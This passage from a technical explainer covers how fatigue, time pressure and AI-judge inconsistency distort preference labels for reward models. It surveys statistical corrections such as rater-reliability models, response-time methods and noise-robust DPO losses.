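But an AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the one the judge gave most often. GPT-4o-mini also tended to favour the answer shown first. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

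The test was deliberately hard, because both answers to each question were good and the judges scored them almost equally. On about a third of the questions, a judge gave the same verdict every time. Both models are small and fairly old, so the rates may not apply to current judges.

Repeating the comparison reduces random error. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The majority can still be wrong, because a judge biased toward longer answers will choose the longer one in most of the 11 runs, just as a group of raters with the same bias would.

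Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding when a model may replace human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test checks whether the model's labels are at least as good as a randomly chosen person's, judged for instance by closeness to the majority, after allowing for the model's lower cost. The researchers tried six models and four ways of instructing them, and at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets. This doesn't mean that any given model would usually pass.

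The result also depends on the people in the comparison. If all three rush and choose the longer answer, a model that does the same will pass. A developer should run the test with rested raters who have enough time, and include check items where the shorter answer is right.

One way to divide the work is to run the AI judge several times on each comparison and send people those where its choices differ. In the lease example, however, the judge might choose the polished wrong answer every time, and no person would review that comparison. Raters would therefore also need a random sample of the comparisons where the judge's choices were consistent. They would still see a higher share of difficult pairs than before, so the time saved should go toward longer time limits and breaks, not a larger quota.

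## Can the labels be corrected afterwards?

A developer who already has labels from tired or hurried raters can try to repair them by estimating how reliable each label is, then giving less weight to the doubtful ones, replacing them or removing them. This can correct errors that vary between raters or over the course of a shift, but not a bias that all the raters share, unless the developer has something besides the labels to compare them with.

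### Estimating each rater's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several doctors makes mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. If several raters have judged the same comparisons, the method works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice on each comparison as a first guess at the better answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match these guesses.
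3. Guess the better answers again, this time giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. A majority vote would choose B. But if A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being the better answer.

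Large preference datasets usually have only one label per comparison, which leaves no majority to start from. Chen and colleagues found a way round this in 2013, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, by adding a reliability η for each rater i to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater i chooses A) = η_i · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_i) · σ(r_B − r_A)

A developer can check a rater's choices against a reward model's scores even if nobody else saw the same pairs. A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one with η = 0.5 chooses at random. A lapse rate of ε is equivalent to η = 1 − ε/2. An η near 0 describes someone who usually picks the worse answer, like the contractor who sabotaged the training. Those labels are still useful because the model in effect reverses them.

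### Reliability that changes during a shift

Both methods give each rater a single reliability score. If someone is right 88% of the time in the morning and 73% in the afternoon, the model will treat them as right about 80% of the time all day. It will then give too little weight to the morning labels and too much to the afternoon labels.

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) assumed that a rater's accuracy changes by a small random amount from one label to the next, and updated their estimate of it as labels came in. This method can track a gradual decline without assuming a cause. However, it is slow to detect a sudden recovery, such as after a lunch break, because it assumes that changes are small. Allowing larger changes would make the estimates jump around.

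Another kind of model assumes that the rater switches between an attentive and an inattentive state. Suppose a rater is right 88% of the time when attentive and 50% when inattentive. On each comparison, an attentive rater has a 2% chance of becoming inattentive, and an inattentive one has a 10% chance of becoming attentive again. The rater is then inattentive for about 17% of comparisons, in stretches of ten on average. One wrong answer on a check item raises the probability that the rater was inattentive at that moment from 17% to 45%, and the probability for the next comparison to 42%. This justifies giving the neighbouring labels less weight, but not deleting them. If only one comparison in twenty is a check item, most inattentive stretches will contain none.

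If fatigue builds up with time on task, a developer can put session position directly into the rater formula. For rater i and comparison j:

P_ij = ε/2 + (1 − ε) · σ(k_i(s_ij) · Δr_j + b_i · x_ij + w · Δc_j)

k_i(s) = exp(α_i − β_i · s)

Here s is the number of hours since the rater's last proper break, and x is +1 if answer A was on the left and −1 if it was on the right. α_i sets the rater's sensitivity at the start of a session, and β_i is the rate at which it falls. With β = 0.23, sensitivity halves in three hours. If y_ij is 1 when the rater chose A and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of the whole dataset is

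Σ [y_ij · log P_ij + (1 − y_ij) · log(1 − P_ij)]

Fitting means finding the scores and rater parameters that make this sum as large as possible. A developer can start with an ordinary reward model that treats all raters alike. The developer then estimates each rater's parameters while holding the scores fixed, and retrains the reward model while holding those parameters fixed. These two steps are repeated until predictions for held-out labels stop improving.

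When fitting the model, the developer has to set the average α to a constant, such as zero, because doubling every sensitivity and halving every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A penalty should also pull each β_i towards the group's average, because fifty comparisons from one rater are too few to estimate that person's own decline.

The fitted model automatically gives less influence to labels from tired raters. Ignoring lapses and biases, a label's information about the difference in scores is k²·P(1 − P). In the lease example, this falls from 0.42 to 0.20 if sensitivity (k) drops from 2 to 1, so a late label counts for about half as much as an early one. But the method depends on raters seeing similar comparisons early and late. If one kind of question always comes last, the model can't distinguish low sensitivity from a small difference in quality, because both produce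 the same choices. No published study appears to have fitted a model like this to preference labels.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

None of these models gets round the limit that Ferrara and colleagues proved, that choices can't reveal a bias every rater shares. They can also fail when only most raters share it. Suppose 70 hurried raters and 30 careful ones judge pairs in which one answer is long and polished and the other is short. The hurried raters choose the long answer 80% of the time, and the careful raters choose it 10% of the time. Two explanations fit:

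| Explanation | Hurried raters are right | Careful raters are right |
|---|---|---|
| The short answers are better | 20% of the time | 90% of the time |
| The long answers are better | 80% of the time | 10% of the time |

Both explanations give the same probability to every recorded choice, so more labels would not help decide between them. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority, which here favours the long answers 59% to 41%, and will tend to settle on the second explanation. It would then count a careful rater's choice as evidence for the opposite answer. Including ordinary comparisons, which careful raters judge well, would somewhat raise the method's estimate of their reliability. But the hurried raters may judge those well too, and could still outvote the careful ones wherever an error is hidden.

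A few check items of the same kind would settle which explanation is right. If a careful rater chooses the short answer on an item where experts know it is right, that choice is nine times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. Two such choices together are 81 times as probable under the first.

The session model seems to offer another way to correct the labels. In it, fatigue lowers k, which weakens the effect of quality but does not change the shortcut term w. If the effect of length stays constant while all other effects weaken, the model will classify it as a shortcut. This works only if fatigue does not change w, and there are reasons to think fatigue could raise or lower it.

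Randomised time limits are more reliable. Suppose raters are randomly assigned a short or long time limit, and they choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time under the short limit and 55% under the long one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the preference for length is 1.0 under the short limit and 0.2 under the long one, so the short limit adds 0.8. The developer can subtract that from the reward model's preference for length. The experiment can't show whether the remaining 0.2 is a sincere liking for thoroughness or a bias that unhurried people also have.

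If the old labels were collected without randomisation, a developer can collect a few thousand new ones from rested raters who have enough time, then compare the two sets. The comparison is fair only if the raters and prompts are similar in both sets.

Subtraction also can't recover what raters never noticed. If nobody opened the lease, no reweighting of their labels will produce the right notice period.

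### What response times can add

A choice records which answer won, but not by how much. Response times can help with that, because in the drift-diffusion model a large difference in quality leads to a quick choice. The model's two formulas combine into

difference = a · (share choosing A − share choosing B) / mean decision time

where a is the decision threshold. With the earlier threshold of 2, a rater chose the better answer 88% of the time and took 3.05 units on average, which gives 2 × 0.76/3.05 = 0.5, the correct difference.

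Decision times are most useful when the choices are nearly unanimous. With a threshold of 1, a difference of 2 produces 98.2% agreement and a difference of 3 produces 99.8%. Telling those two rates apart would take hundreds of choices, but the mean decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that when scores are a simple weighted sum of an answer's features, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while using times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their method first makes rough estimates r₀ of the difference in scores and t of the average decision time. With the threshold set to 1, it then chooses the final difference r to minimise the average of

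(Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

where Y is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and T is the recorded time. Without the middle term, any mistake in t would pass straight into r. With it, small mistakes in both rough estimates largely cancel.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) uses a simpler loss. For a choice z made in time t, the loss is t·g²/2 − z·g, where g is the estimate. This is smallest when g = z/t, so a quick choice pulls the estimate further from zero than a slow one.

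Response times can also help when raters sincerely disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 2, again with a threshold of 1. B is ahead by 0.2 points on average, yet raters choose A 54% of the time, because the choices don't show how strong each preference is. B's supporters decide faster, taking 0.48 units of time on average, compared with 0.76 for A's supporters. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average preference. They estimate the threshold from the quickest responses, weight each choice according to its time, and average the results. Their method works even when raters are anonymous and each gives only one label.

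In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a reward model that must adapt to a new rater from a few of that person's choices, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding average response times solves this problem. In one of their simulations, adding response times raised accuracy from 78% to 89% for unfamiliar kinds of rater, but lowered it from 94% to 88% for raters like those in the training data.

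*ResponseRank*, from December 2025, makes the weakest assumptions. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for the faster ones. Only the order of the times affects training, so if a rater took 40, 70 and 150 seconds over three comparisons, changing the 150 to 500 would make no difference. The method uses ordinary Bradley–Terry training for any comparison that has nothing to be ranked against.

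| Study | Choices | Response times | Result with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated, including choices between real AI-generated images | Simulated | In one test with 2,000 comparisons, squared error 29–50% lower than with choices alone |
| *ResponseRank* | Simulated | Simulated | Matched Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data |
| *ResponseRank* | Real, 227 crowdworkers judging AI answers | Real | Performed poorly |
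| Echenique and colleagues, 2025 | Real, money now or later | Real | Better predictions than choices alone, with 6% errors on new choices |
| Echenique and colleagues, 2026 | Real, the same experiment (98 people) | Real | Similarity to the average preference of 0.998, against 0.993–0.994 (1 is perfect) |
| Sun and colleagues | Real, 42 people choosing between foods | Real | Accuracy for new people rose from 63% to 71%, given 16 examples of their choices |

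The simulated results are the least surprising, because Sawarni and colleagues generated the response times from the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. Even so, decisions improved less than scores did. In the test with 2,000 comparisons, the loss from picking worse options fell by only 14–20%.

All the gains found with real response times come from choices about money or food. People can take in two sums of money at a glance, but a rater comparing two AI responses may have to read several paragraphs to find a mistake. The two studies by Echenique and colleagues use the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other independently.

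The only test with real rating times and AI answers failed. Raters in that test also had to grade the strength of each preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times, and *ResponseRank* suggests that this may explain the failure. When the researchers instead ranked comparisons by how many of four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. But agreement is a risky substitute for rating times when raters are hurried, because the method will treat a mistake they all make as a strong preference.

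### Why fatigue and hurry distort the times

These methods assume that a slow choice means a close comparison, but a tired rater can be slow on an easy one. With a threshold of 2, a rested rater takes 1.93 units of time on a comparison with a drift of 1. If tiredness halves the drift, the same comparison takes 3.05 units, as long as a rested rater would take on a harder one. A deadline has the opposite effect, because it makes raters choose quickly even when the comparison is hard.

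In the table, the true difference is always 0.5, and the developer assumes a threshold of 2 throughout.

| Rater | Better answer chosen | Mean time | Estimate from choices alone | Estimate from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, no hurry | 88% | 3.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tired (drift halved) | 73% | 3.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tired, but slows down to stay accurate (drift halved, threshold 4) | 88% | 12.19 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
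| Hurried (threshold 1) | 73% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show the worrying cases. The tired rater who takes extra care gives good labels, but using the response times shrinks the estimate to a quarter of its true size. The hurried rater makes more than twice as many mistakes as the rested one, and using the times doubles the estimate. If the developer knew that the hurried rater's threshold was 1, the estimate would return to 0.5. Knowing the tired rater's threshold would help less, giving 0.25, because a tired rater's weak evidence produces the same choices and times as a close comparison.

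Mixing hurried and careful raters causes a further problem. Echenique and colleagues (2026) show that when raters' thresholds vary, the estimated threshold approaches the lowest one as the data grow. Suppose some raters hurry with a threshold of 1 while the rest have a threshold of 2. The published weighting formula gives a careful rater's choice after 3.05 units a weight of 0.19 with the correct threshold of 2, but only about 0.0001 with a threshold of 1, so the choice would barely count. A minority of rushed raters could therefore outweigh the careful ones, although the estimate may not fall to 1 in a dataset of ordinary size.

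Reading time adds to the difficulty. If a rater reads for 200 seconds and decides in 20, a 10% error in the estimated reading time is 20 seconds, as long as the decision itself. Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in this delay have little effect on their estimate, but that result doesn't cover an error as large as the decision time.

### Comparing like with like

*ResponseRank* deals with part of this by comparing times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from the same rater. If tiredness makes every label in a group take 30% longer, their order doesn't change, so the training doesn't either. The simulations included five groups whose speeds differed by random factors, and grouping was essential. With drift-diffusion data, accuracy was 76.3% for Bradley–Terry training without times, 77.7% with times ranked within groups, and 69.9% with all times ranked together.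 Shuffling the times at random gave 67.2%, so misleading times can be worse than none.

To account for fatigue and time pressure, a developer could group labels by rater, time limit, hour of the session and length of the answers. Echenique and colleagues recommend something similar for their own method, with a separate threshold for each task type or interface. But the groups quickly become small. If a rater's 60 comparisons in a shift are split evenly across four parts of the session and three ranges of length, each group has only five labels. A group with one label offers no advantage over ordinary training.

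Grouping comparisons can't fix a wrong order within a group. Under a three-minute limit, a close comparison and a clear but lengthy one may both end at 2:59. If a rater clicks at random after ten seconds, that comparison will go to the top of the ranking. A rater who quickly picks the polished answer about the lease and misses its error will appear to have a strong, well-founded preference. *ResponseRank* grouped the real labels by rater and by length, but response times still didn't help.

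### Removing, reweighting or replacing suspect labels

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels come from the end of long sessions, when raters' sensitivity had halved. If the errors are random, deleting those labels wastes data. Keeping them at the right weight gives 12% more information than deleting them, based on the information figures from the lease example. Replacing them with labels from rested raters gives 25% more than deleting them, but the developer has to pay for 2,000 new comparisons.

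The ranking changes if the suspect labels share a bias. In the earlier example, halving their weight would still leave 1.7 points of the 3-point shift, and only removing or replacing the labels would eliminate it. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error the labels contain could relabel a random sample of the suspect comparisons before deciding what to do with the rest.

The sample of labels to redo should be random, rather than limited to those that disagree with the reward model's predictions. If the model has already learned to favour long answers, the labels that disagree with it will include many from careful raters who chose a short, correct answer. A second hurried rater, or an AI judge with the same bias, would then replace those labels with wrong ones.

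Another option is to leave the data alone and change the training loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses a correction for labels that are reversed at random. If e is the share of reversed labels and L is the usual loss, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) · L(recorded winner) − e · L(other answer)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random reversals. A lapse rate of 0.2 corresponds to e = 0.1. The correction becomes unstable when errors are common. At e = 0.4, the loss for each recorded label has a weight of 3 and the loss for its opposite has a weight of −2, so a single mistake has a large effect. Label smoothing is a milder alternative that adds a little of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. It discourages overconfident scores but doesn't restore differences that lapses have shrunk.

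Both losses usually assume one error rate for the whole dataset, which can make the distortion worse. In the earlier case, raters lapse on 5% of short comparisons and 40% of long ones, so a true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.83 and 0.99. If the dataset is half short and half long, the average lapse rate is 22.5%, and correcting at that rate gives 3.37 for the short comparisons and 1.35 for the long ones. The estimate from short comparisons was 1.8 times the estimate from long ones before the correction and is 2.5 times as large after it. Separate rates would bring both estimates back to 2, but the developer would need check items of each length to measure those rates.

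Filters that delete fast choices can also remove the best raters' labels. In the drift-diffusion model, an expert who takes in evidence twice as fast as the average rater decides in 1.93 time units instead of 3.05 and is right 98% of the time instead of 88%. A rule that deletes every choice made in under two units would throw out many of this expert's labels. Speed is a reason to suspect a rater only if the rater also does badly on hard check items.

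Filters based on disagreement are more dangerous because they can make opinion look more lopsided than it is. Suppose 70% of raters think a grieving user needs practical advice and 30% think the user needs comfort. The fitted difference is 0.85. If a filter treats the minority as unreliable and deletes half of their labels, the majority's share rises to 82% and the difference to 1.54, even though no rater's opinion has changed. The reversed verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of harm scores suggest that filtering by inconsistency isn't safe either.

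A developer can reduce this danger by removing labels based on working conditions, such as a two-minute limit or a fifth hour of work, and applying the same rule to all raters regardless of which response they preferred. Even then, people who need more time to read, or who can only work long shifts, may lose more of their labels, so the developer should check whose opinions the rule removes. Rested raters from the same groups could then judge the removed comparisons again.
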